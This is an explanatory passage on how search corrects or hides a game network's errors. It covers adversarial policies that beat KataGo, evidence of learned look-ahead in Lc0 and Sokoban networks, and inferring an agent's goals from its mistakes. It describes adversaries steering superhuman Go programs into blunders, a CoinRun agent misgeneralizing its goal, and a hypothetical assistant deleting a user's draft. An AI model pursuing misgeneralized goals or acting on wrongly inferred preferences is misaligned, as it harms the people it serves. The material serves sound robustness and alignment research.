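### Value errors that search hides

An agent can play perfectly with search even when its network's estimates are inaccurate. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on ordinary tic-tac-toe, four-by-four tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, all of which are solved. Ordinary tic-tac-toe is small enough that they could compare the network's value estimate with the true value of every legal position.

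With search, the program quickly learned to play tic-tac-toe optimally, but its value estimates were much worse. The researchers measured the squared error of each estimate, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so the largest possible error was 4. About 4% of positions had an error above 3, so in those positions the network confidently predicted a loss when the position was won or a win when it was lost. The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited during training.

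These errors did little harm in normal games for two reasons. A program that plays well from the opening seldom reaches the positions it misjudges. And in a game as short as tic-tac-toe, search can often reach the end and use the actual result instead of an estimate.

To find badly judged positions in the two larger games, Grupen and colleagues made the program play against itself, always choosing the move that its search rated lowest. Across 100,000 games of each, they collected endgame positions with a squared error above 1. There were 10,241 in four-by-four tic-tac-toe, with an average error of 2.63, and 52,768 in Connect Four, with an average of 2.36.

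The network's two outputs also contradicted each other in some positions, where the raw policy chose a winning move but the value estimate predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training scores the two outputs separately and includes no check that they agree.

Grupen and colleagues then changed the training method in two ways. During self-play, the program sometimes chose its move by comparing the value estimates of the resulting positions instead of using the search's probabilities. They also added a rotated, mirrored or color-swapped copy of every position to the training data, picking the copy whose value estimate differed most from the original's. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, these changes reduced the average error on unfamiliar positions from 1.44 to 0.64 and roughly halved the disagreement between the two outputs.

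Grupen's dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, reports a gap between AlphaZero's raw and searched play in tic-tac-toe, which the new method also narrowed. The new method's raw policy was much stronger than the original, though still not perfect, and play with search remained optimal. The test sampled moves from the raw policy, so some of the remaining mistakes may be moves that the network rated low but played by chance.

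In these tests, search corrected every mistake in both programs' raw policies, so the recovered share was 100% and the gap accurately measured each raw policy's shortfall. But the two programs played equally well with search, so their gaps differed only because of the training method. A large gap may mean that search is correcting mistakes that a different training method would have taught the network to avoid.

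### Weaknesses that remain after search

Rarely visited positions become important when an opponent steers the game toward them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to do this against KataGo. The resulting adversary loses to most amateurs, but it beats KataGo by drawing it into positions where KataGo makes serious blunders. It still wins when KataGo uses a very large search.

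| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None (raw policy) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. The first two rows use a version with a small rule added to prevent a different kind of blunder, and the last row uses the original. The versions are about equally strong, so the rows are roughly comparable.

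The recovered share is unusually low in these results. A perfect player should win nearly every game against an opponent that amateurs can beat, so the raw policy's shortfall against this adversary is close to 100 percentage points. Searching 4,096 positions per move recovers about 4 of those points, and searching 10 million recovers about 28. Someone who compared KataGo's raw play in these games with its play at 4,096 positions per move would see almost no difference and could easily conclude there was little left to improve.

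The measured benefit of search depends partly on the opponent. An earlier adversary, which exploited a different weakness, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's raw policy but only 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move. When Wang and colleagues gave the same adversary an exact model of KataGo's search, it won 88% of games at 8 visits. Part of the apparent improvement therefore came from the adversary failing to predict KataGo's moves, rather than from search correcting the weakness.

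Another strong program might not have been a better reference. The main adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained against. Programs trained in similar ways can share a weakness, so an outside engine may rate the same blunder as a good move.

Efforts to remove the weakness have only partly succeeded. KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022, and the improved networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One won 65% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 at 4,096 visits. Another won 56% against a network from May 2024 at 65,536 visits.

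The researchers also tried a more thorough defense, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had trained against, usually with as few as 16 visits. But the final adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for KataGo's defense, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, though it did less well against larger searches. The third defense was a Go program trained with a different type of network, a vision transformer, and it had the same weakness. All three defenses were vulnerable to newly trained adversaries.

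The type of network has been ruled out as the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that only plays copies of itself may learn a way of judging positions that works in nearly all its games but fails badly in a few. Its opponent misjudges the same positions, so it does not exploit the error. Humans handle these positions easily, so even an amateur can be a better reference here than KataGo's own search.

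## Planning that already happens inside the network

A network may already plan within a single pass, so comparing its own choices with its choices after search doesn't necessarily compare reflex with deliberation. If the network does look ahead internally, a small measured gap could mean that it already does much of the planning that search would do, that it has memorized good responses to such positions, or both. The difference matters because memorized responses are likely to fail in unfamiliar positions, while a planning procedure is more likely to work there.

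### Direct and amortized optimization

AI safety researchers distinguish two ways a system can arrive at a good action. *Direct optimization* computes a good action for the case at hand, such as by generating options and comparing their likely results. Monte Carlo tree search is the standard example. *Amortized optimization* uses a mapping, learned in training, from situations to good actions.

A direct optimizer can improve its answer by running longer. Given the rules of chess and enough computation, it could play arbitrarily well without seeing any games. An amortized optimizer would need examples from millions of games, and its play in a new position would depend on how well it generalizes from them.

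By this classification, the raw policy is amortized and the search is direct. But the classification describes how training produced the network, and the network may still plan within a single pass. Some argue that it can't, because a *feed-forward* network, which passes its input once through a fixed number of layers, has no loops and cannot branch as a tree search does. Critics reply that nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires, and that feed-forward networks can compute a very wide range of functions. Settling the dispute requires evidence from inside the network, because a large collection of learned rules of thumb could produce the same good moves as planning.

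### Look-ahead in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Lc0's policy network without any search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal values, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test what information it stores in a particular square's activations.

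Jenner and colleagues needed positions that simple rules of thumb would not solve, so they started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller Lc0 network could solve and those that the full network got wrong, since there would be no reason to expect the full network to represent the correct line in the puzzles it failed. About 22,500 remained. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

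If the network considers the rook move before choosing the knight move, its choice should depend on information stored on h4. To test this, the researchers used *activation patching*. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the full network's choice but barely affected the smaller network's. They then ran the full network on the original position but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If the correct move became less likely, the square held information that the choice depended on.

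Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a move with probability p. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from patching any other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had changed, averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

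Two other experiments supported the same conclusion. The network passes information between squares through *attention heads*, each of which assigns a weight to every pair of squares. One head often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting the weight for that pair to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The researchers also trained a *probe*, a simple model that reads information from activations. The probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

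These results come from difficult puzzles that the network solved, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. The selection also favored sacrifices. The opponent's reply went to the same square as the first move in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the other chosen puzzles. Jenner and colleagues tested a single line of play in each puzzle, so they did not show that the network compares several lines, as a search does.

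*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence that a chess network compares alternative lines of play. In 609 selected puzzles, the network gave about equal probability to two good first moves. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although probes identified the seventh with low accuracy.

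But the results varied greatly with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified was most important when the opponent captured on the square the first move went to. When the first three moves all went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

In the puzzles where the network's internal look-ahead works, its raw policy already accounts for moves that a search would otherwise have to find. A small gap between its choices with and without search in these puzzles therefore does not show that it chose without looking ahead.

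### Correct plans that do not reach the output

A large gap can also be misleading, because the network may find the right move internally and then choose another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the same Lc0 network would choose if the layers after a given point contributed nothing. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the correct move's probability was below 10% throughout the first half of the network, 53% after layer 12 and 71% in the final output.

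In other puzzles, the correct move ranked first in an earlier layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using nearly the same selection method as Jenner and colleagues. The network still seemed to look ahead in these puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching its destination had an unusually large effect.

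The final layers appeared to favor safer moves. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, while the network chose a quiet move in 68%. When the researchers changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The network's own value estimate had favored the correct move over the chosen one in 97% of the forgotten puzzles.

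The researchers then gave the program different search budgets. They also tested a version that took its move probabilities from the next-to-last layer but kept the same value estimate. The table shows how often each version chose the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles.

| Positions searched | Policy from final layer | Policy from next-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% |
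| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first entry is zero because the researchers selected puzzles that the network got wrong. In 43.7% of these puzzles, the correct move was still the network's first choice one layer before the output, so the rise in success rate from 0% to 99.1% with search does not show that the network was unable to find these moves without it.

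Skipping the final layer would not generally improve the network. In a tournament between policies taken from different layers, the final layer added about 600 rating points. Its preference for safe moves probably helps in most games but hurts in these unusual positions. An observer predicting the raw policy's moves should still expect it to miss these combinations, whatever the earlier layers contain.

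### Extra thinking steps in Sokoban

Lc0's network does the same amount of computation in every position. A *recurrent* network keeps an internal state that it updates repeatedly, so researchers can let it compute for longer before it acts. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

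The best network had three recurrent layers and ran them three times before each action. It learned from rewards, without a simulator or a built-in search procedure. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of standard-difficulty test levels. A large feed-forward network solved 96%, and an agent designed to simulate future steps solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They expected a planning agent to generalize to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra thinking time. Their network met all three expectations, but these tests cannot show what it computes.

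Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and used a probe on its activations to predict the direction in which a box would leave each square of the grid. Together, these predictions form a plan for the level, and they were correct for at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. When the researchers edited the activations to change a predicted direction, the box moved in the new direction in 49% of cases. In many of the failures, that push would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate was 82.5%.

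Other studies of the same type of network support the existence of internal plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines whether the network plans or only follows complex rules of thumb. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, its experiments on 200 handmade levels also showed that changing the internal plan changes what the agent does. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies parts of the network that directly represent the agent's tendency to move in a given direction, soon or much later.

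Researchers give the network more time by showing it the starting position repeatedly without carrying out the actions it chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six of these *thinking steps* raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the benefit declined slightly beyond 16 steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports the same 4.7% increase, but from ten steps rather than six.

During the thinking steps, the plan in the network's activations became longer and more accurate. The extra time also prevented premature pushes. The network solved some levels only when given six thinking steps. Without them, it pushed the first box in these levels onto a target about four steps too early.

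Taufeeque and colleagues found little evidence that the network searches in the strict sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They could not find where it might store the value of each plan. The benefit of thinking time also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined in the same level. They have low confidence in this conclusion because the network may search in a way that their tests would miss. They did find that the network's plan improves with computation, so the network does more than give a fixed response to the starting position.

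The network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which gives it extra time to compute even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin within the first five steps of a level, and adding six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of those early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Its success rate without added thinking steps therefore already reflects some extra computation, so the 4.7% improvement probably understates how much the network relies on repeated computation.

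### A second kind of gap

The improvement from thinking steps can be defined in the same way as the measured gap:

thinking gap = V(with k extra internal steps) − V(with no extra steps)

V is again the true value, which in Sokoban could be the share of levels solved. Like the measured gap, the thinking gap is a lower bound on the shortfall from perfect play. Both also depend on a budget, which for the thinking gap is the number of extra steps k.

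The two gaps differ in where the improvement comes from. An external search follows a procedure that a programmer wrote and uses a simulator to compute the results of each action. During thinking steps, the network receives the same position again and updates its state with the procedure it learned in training. It gets no new information about the level, so any improvement has to come from the network itself.

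A large thinking gap is therefore better evidence of an ability that the network has but does not fully use. Exhaustive search can make even a random tic-tac-toe network play perfectly, but there is no reason to expect a recurrent network with random weights to improve when it runs for longer. However, if the network has learned something false about the game, thinking steps give it no outside information to correct the error.

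The thinking gap is also easier to measure in one respect, because the observer only needs a way to repeat the input and hold back the agent's action, not a simulator that can try out future actions. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering use extra computation in a similar way.

A shrinking thinking gap is as ambiguous as a shrinking measured gap. Throughout training, Taufeeque and colleagues compared the network's success with eight extra thinking steps and with none. The benefit of the extra steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It later plateaued on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. The researchers suggest that the network had learned better rules for when to think on medium levels, so it needed the extra steps less.

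### Telling the cases apart

An observer can vary internal computation and external search separately:

1. On familiar positions, test the network at several numbers of extra internal steps without search.
2. Fix the number of internal steps and test several search budgets.
3. Combine extra steps with search to see whether they correct the same mistakes.
4. Repeat all three tests on positions unlike the training data, scoring every version by true results.

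In the second test, if the search carries a recurrent network's internal state from one simulated position to the next, the network also runs more internal steps. The result then mixes the effect of search with the effect of extra computation inside the network. To avoid this, every version should run the same number of internal steps before it gives its move probabilities for a position.

The table gives invented success rates for three agents that look identical on familiar levels.

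| Agent | Familiar, alone | Familiar, search | Unfamiliar, alone | Unfamiliar, extra steps | Unfamiliar, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 93% | 40% | 41% | 75% |
| B | 90% | 93% | 65% | 78% | 80% |
| C | 90% | 93% | 85% | 85% | 88% |

All three agents have a measured gap of 3 percentage points on familiar levels. Agent A probably relies on memorized responses, since it does badly on unfamiliar levels and extra steps barely help. Agent B seems to have an internal procedure that can use more time. If extra steps and search together raised its success rate only to 81%, they would mostly be correcting the same failures.

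Agent C is harder to interpret. It may finish its planning within the normal number of steps, or it may have learned rules of thumb that apply widely. Success rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so an observer would have to look inside the network. An observer would also have to look inside a feed-forward network such as Lc0's, which has no extra steps to run. One way is to block information from the squares of future moves, as Jenner and colleagues did, and measure how much worse the network's choice of move becomes.

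The fourth test needs true results because the network's value estimates may also be less reliable in unfamiliar positions.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their Sokoban network on levels larger than any in its training. The network's output layers accepted only 10 × 10 grids, so the researchers replaced them with a simpler readout and left the recurrent layers unchanged. On a separate collection of levels, the modified network solved 221 of the 486 levels that fit within the original limits (45%) and 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions (13%). Memorized responses to whole levels cannot easily explain the successes on larger grids. The failures are less informative because the new readout did not perfectly reproduce the original network's choices.

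They also built simple but long zigzag levels of increasing size. The network solved every level up to 15 × 15 and none from 16 × 16 upward, however many thinking steps it received. The thinking gap on the larger levels was therefore zero, even though the network failed all of them.

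## Using the gap to tell an agent's mistakes from its goals

To infer an agent's goal from its actions, an observer has to assume a model of how the agent turns goals into actions. This inference is called *inverse planning*, or *inverse reinforcement learning* when the goal is a reward function, which scores every action in every state. If the model expects too few mistakes, the observer will take some errors for preferences, and the reverse will happen if it expects too many. The gap between an agent's choices with and without search could make the model more realistic, because it shows which choices more computation would change.

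### Why behavior alone is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the agent wants, and the *planner* p takes any reward function and returns a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy π. A pair is compatible with that policy if p(R) = π.

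Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because we can define a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Watching the agent for longer does not help, since the proof already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. The table applies three of the compatible pairs to the player who moved the knight to f7 and missed the mate in two.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the knight move |
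|---|---|---|
| Follows π and ignores the reward | 0 for everything | The player has no goal |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, 0 for the rest | The player wanted to make exactly this move |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in π, 0 for the rest | The player disliked this move most and chose it for that reason |

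Nobody would seriously propose these explanations, and one might expect a preference for simplicity to eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so a program for any compatible pair needs only a short addition to produce π. Each pair in the table takes only a few more instructions to build from π. Therefore, in any reasonable programming language:

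length of a pair in the table ≤ length of the simplest compatible pair + a small constant

A sensible explanation, such as that a player wants to win but overlooks certain combinations, has to specify what the player overlooks and when. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this makes it more complex than the pairs in the table. One of their examples is a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of human planning would need to include many such details.

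Choosing the simplest explanation does not determine the sign of the goal either. If a planner and a reward function explain the behavior, so does the opposite planner with the opposite reward function, and the second pair is about as simple as the first. An assistant that chose the wrong pair would work toward whatever the agent most wanted to avoid. Without further assumptions, the assistant has no safe policy, because for any policy it follows, some reward function compatible with the behavior makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

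Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. The observer can't get these from observation alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong.

### The assumption that the gap supplies

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for the weakest assumptions that would make the problem solvable. They first assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. This still allows the reversed pair, so they added a second assumption, either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its goal in some of the tasks and can study its planning there. They then trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planner.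 Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was an inaccurate planner, and this worsened the results far more than learning the bias improved them.

An observer who uses the gap assumes that the agent chooses roughly as a search with its own network would at some limited budget, so the observer doesn't have to learn a planner from scratch. This assumption rules out the planner that ignores its reward, because a search's choices depend on the goal. It also rules out the player who wanted exactly this move, as long as the candidate goals are outcomes, such as winning or keeping the queen, and not individual moves.

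A search for the lowest score, using value estimates with the opposite sign, would make the same choices as the ordinary search. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out this reversed pair of search and estimates, but the observer can reject it using the network's history, because training rewarded the network for winning.

With these assumptions in place, the observer can compare goals as follows:

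1. List the candidate goals as outcomes, and decide how plausible each one is beforehand.
2. For each goal, run a search that scores outcomes by that goal, and record the action probabilities at several budgets.
3. On tasks where the agent's goal is known, estimate how often its choices match each budget.
4. Calculate how probable the observed actions are under each goal, averaging over the budgets, and combine the result with the initial plausibility.

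The second step can fail if the observer uses the agent's own raw policy and includes a search budget of zero. At that budget, the action probabilities are those of the raw policy, whatever the candidate goal, so every goal explains the agent's unsearched actions equally well. This is the same problem as allowing a planner that ignores its reward. To avoid it, the observer needs a different starting policy for each goal, perhaps from networks trained to pursue that goal. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from how the choices change as the budget grows.

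### Noisily rational choice

The most widely used alternative does not model computation at all. *Noisily rational* choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the agent usually takes good actions but sometimes errs at random:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

This is the exponential formula for search with equal priors and β in place of 1/η. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows its choices approach perfect play. The value here is the true value under the agent's goal, assuming the best possible play afterwards.

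The formula depends on how much value an error loses but not on how hard the right action is to find. Suppose the best action is worth 1, the only alternative is worth 0, and β = 2. The agent then chooses correctly 88% of the time, whether the right action is obvious or takes an hour to calculate.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) uses a maze to show why this matters. An agent walks to an orange star when both it and a blue star are easy to find, but walks to the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to work out, even if that route isn't any longer. A person would naturally conclude that the agent prefers orange but cannot always find the way.

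Suppose the agent reaches the orange star in ten easy mazes and the blue one in ten hard mazes. The true values are the same in all twenty, so the noisily rational model has to give the same probabilities in all of them. Its best fit is 50% for each star, which would mean the agent has no preference, and even this fit gives the observed sequence a probability of only about one in a million. A model in which the agent prefers orange but can look only a few steps ahead could predict all twenty choices. More data of the same kind would make an observer using the noisily rational model more confident that the agent is indifferent.

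### Inferring a search budget from behavior

Jacob and colleagues replace random noise with a hidden search budget. In their *latent inference budget model*, the agent draws a budget n for each decision, searches until the budget runs out and then acts. The observer does not see n, so the model averages over all its possible values:

P(action | state, goal) = sum over n of P(n) × P(action | state, goal, n)

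Suppose an agent uses a budget of 1 for 60% of its decisions and a budget of 10 for the other 40%. If it would choose a certain wrong turn with probability 0.9 at the small budget and 0.1 at the large one, the overall probability of that turn is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Seeing the wrong turn raises the probability that the agent was using the small budget from 60% to 0.54 / 0.58, or 93%.

To fit the model, Jacob and colleagues look for the goals and the distribution of budgets that together make all the observed actions most probable. Many search methods, including Monte Carlo tree search, are *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any point and give an answer. With these methods, one run to the largest budget also provides the answers for all the smaller ones, so each budget doesn't need its own search. The eight rows of the three-move example, for instance, came from a single search.

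They tested the model on mazes, a language game and chess. The table shows how often each model predicted correctly.

| Test | No search or extra reasoning | Alternative model | Latent budget model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: next action | 5% | 20% | 44% |
| Color game, grouped by player skill: intended color | 83.3% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Color game, grouped by difficulty: intended color | 83.3% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
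| Chess, grouped by player rating: next move | 42.06% | 43.77% | 44.17% |

In the maze test, five simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead for the most rewarding of five exits. The latent budget model recovered these depths almost perfectly. The noisily rational model, the alternative in the first three rows, found no clear difference between the five agents. Random guessing among four directions would score 25%, so the accuracy figures are hard to interpret in absolute terms. The conditions were also ideal, because the latent budget model had generated the data. Even so, Jacob and colleagues trace its remaining errors to the rewards it inferred for the exits, which suggests that the agents' search depths were easier to recover than their goals.

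The language game data covers nearly 47,000 rounds played by people. A speaker sees three colors and describes one of them so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker who thinks about how the listener will interpret the word might call a purple patch "blue" to distinguish it from another purple patch. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning. The inferred budgets were plausible, in that speakers went beyond literal descriptions only in the hardest rounds and the weakest players never did. But knowing the budget hardly helped to identify the intended color, which is the hidden goal in this game. The model did 0.1 percentage points better than noisily rational choice in one grouping and 0.8 worse in the other.

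For chess, Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about six million human moves and used it to guide a tree search. They then fitted the budgets to moves by players in three rating bands. The inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The alternative model in this test was only slightly less accurate. It varied the search's exploration constant c, which controls how closely the search follows the raw policy.

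These chess budgets measure skill relative to this particular network. Each is the amount of search that makes the network play like a given group of people, so a budget of 100 does not mean that a player considered 100 positions. The test also relied on the assumption that everyone was trying to win. It therefore supports using budgets to measure competence when the goal is known, but it could not show whether they help to discover an unknown goal.

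An observer with access to an agent's network can skip part of this inference by running the search directly at several budgets.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent can take action X or action Y. Y is clearly better under the goal the observer expects, yet the raw policy chooses X 80% of the time. The observer runs a search guided by the agent's own value estimate. The table shows two hypothetical results.

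| Simulations | X chosen, first case | X chosen, second case |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw policy) | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 30% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 81% |

If the raw policy chooses X but search rejects it, that suggests X was a mistake, because the agent's own value estimates favor another move once later moves are considered. This isn't proof, since search sometimes replaces a good move with a bad one. If search also chooses X, the agent may have a goal that X serves, or search may be repeating the raw policy's mistake.

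How far the second case should change the observer's mind depends on how often search corrects mistakes of this kind. Suppose that the observer initially gives a mistake a probability of 90% and a different goal 10%. Suppose also that search always keeps X if the agent has a different goal. If X is a mistake, search corrects it with a probability roughly equal to the recovered share r, measured on tasks with a known goal. If search keeps X, then:

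probability of a different goal = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − r))

The next table uses three recovered shares from the tests against perfect play.

| Source of the recovered share | r | Probability of a different goal |
|---|---|---|
| Strong chess network, small endgames, 400 simulations | 98.5% | 88% |
| Strong Go network, hard endgame problems, 100 visits | 37% | 15% |
| Weak Go network, same problems, 100 visits | 6% | 11% |

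If the agent's choice stays the same after search, the probability that it has a different goal rises from 10% to 88% in one setting and barely changes in another. These figures are approximate because the recovered share also subtracts the mistakes that search introduces. Still, they show that an unchanged choice is strong evidence of an unusual goal only where search is known to correct nearly all mistakes. The observer also needs r for decisions as hard as this one.

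### Whose values guide the search

The main objection to this method is that it is circular. A search needs a way to score outcomes, and any score reflects a goal. Observers who use the task's official reward as the score assume the goal they want to test. For example, if a chess player avoids a quick mate because it enjoys long games, a search for the fastest win would choose the mate, and the player's choice would look like an error.

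The alternative is to use the agent's own value estimate, as in the invented example. This preserves whatever goal the network has learned, but also the network's misjudgments.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows how hard it can be to tell an agent's mistakes from its goals. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ignored it and ran skillfully to the end.

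Suppose an observer scores the search by the official reward. The search goes to the coin, so the agent's run to the end of the level looks like a large mistake, and the observer concludes that the agent is incompetent. If the observer instead scores the search by the agent's value estimate, and that estimate is high near the end of the level, the search runs to the end too. The gap is then small, and the observer concludes that the agent is competent but has a different goal.

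The second conclusion seems closer to the truth, but one could also say that the agent wants the coin and wrongly expects to find it at the end of the level. The network learned to predict reward, and in training the reward was always there. Both descriptions fit the same value estimates and actions.

The table shows how each kind of search would treat a puzzling action. It assumes that search with the official reward evaluates outcomes accurately unless the mistake is too deep for the search to reach.

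| Reason for the puzzling action | Search with the official reward | Search with the agent's own values |
|---|---|---|
| The raw policy slips, but the agent's values are right | Rejects the action | Rejects the action |
| The agent's values misjudge the outcome | Rejects the action | Keeps the action |
| The agent has a different goal | Rejects the action | Keeps the action |
| The mistake is too deep for either search | Keeps the action | Keeps the action |

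Running both searches identifies the raw policy's mistakes. Lc0's "forgotten puzzles" are mostly mistakes of this kind. The network's own value estimate and its search usually favored the correct move in these puzzles, but an observer could easily mistake the raw policy's quiet moves for a desire to keep pieces safe.

The two middle rows remain identical, so the observer needs another way to tell misjudgments from goals, such as testing the agent closer to the outcome. If an agent misjudges a chess position because it cannot see twenty moves ahead, the misjudgment should usually disappear as the result gets near, while a preference should remain. In CoinRun, the observer could place the agent one step from a coin and see whether the agent takes it. If it does not, poor planning is an unlikely explanation, although the agent may never have learned to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place.

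### When the model of mistakes is wrong

An observer who misunderstands an agent's mistakes will also misunderstand its goals. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. If the observer instead assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards, the student will seem to enjoy the long nights of writing. An assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

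The latent budget model of the maze assumes that mistakes come from looking too few steps ahead. Shah and colleagues simulated an agent with this limitation, and it walked to small nearby rewards and never discovered the larger one farther away. Raw game networks do not generally fail this way. Lc0's raw policy, for example, also missed short wins in chess endgames. An observer who modeled it as a shallow planner would expect it to find every short win, and might look for a motive when the network missed one.

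Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions do no harm. They consider an observer with unlimited data who assumes noisily rational choice, while the agent actually follows some other rule that gives every action a positive probability. The observer is guaranteed to infer a reward function with the right optimal policies if and only if the following holds in every state:

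the agent's most probable actions = the optimal actions

The agent's other probabilities can take any form. But the condition fails in the mate-in-two position, where Lc0's raw policy preferred the knight move. An observer who assumed the player was noisily rational would conclude that the knight move was the best way to achieve the player's goal. Inferring the goal from the search-improved policy would avoid this error.

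But search rarely satisfies the condition everywhere, and even the strong chess network made some endgame mistakes at its largest budget. The theorem guarantees nothing then, but it doesn't show that the inferred goal would be far wrong, because it treats two reward functions as equivalent only if they have exactly the same optimal policies.

Skalse and Abate also prove that assuming perfectly optimal choice leaves no room for error, but that a noisily rational observer with the wrong β still recovers the correct ranking of all policies. A single figure for overall competence, such as a rating, works much like β, so with enough data this observer does not need an accurate one. The noisily rational model lacks information about which decisions the agent gets wrong. The gap can provide this if the observer records it for each decision instead of averaging it.

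Skalse and Abate (2024) study how large the errors in an inferred reward function can be in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they have almost nothing in common. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the agent discounts future rewards, or about how actions change the environment, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one. Small errors in the observed policy can also be serious, because very different reward functions can lead to almost identical policies.

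These are worst cases, and the first two depend on reward functions chosen to expose the problem. A board game also avoids the error about the environment, since the observer knows the rules exactly, but a task where the search relies on a learned simulator does not. The 2024 paper suggests that limiting the possible reward functions could reduce the risk, and comparing a short list of candidate goals is one way to do so. The list has to include the true goal, because the procedure will select the candidate that fits best even if all of them are wrong.

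### Measuring goal-directedness

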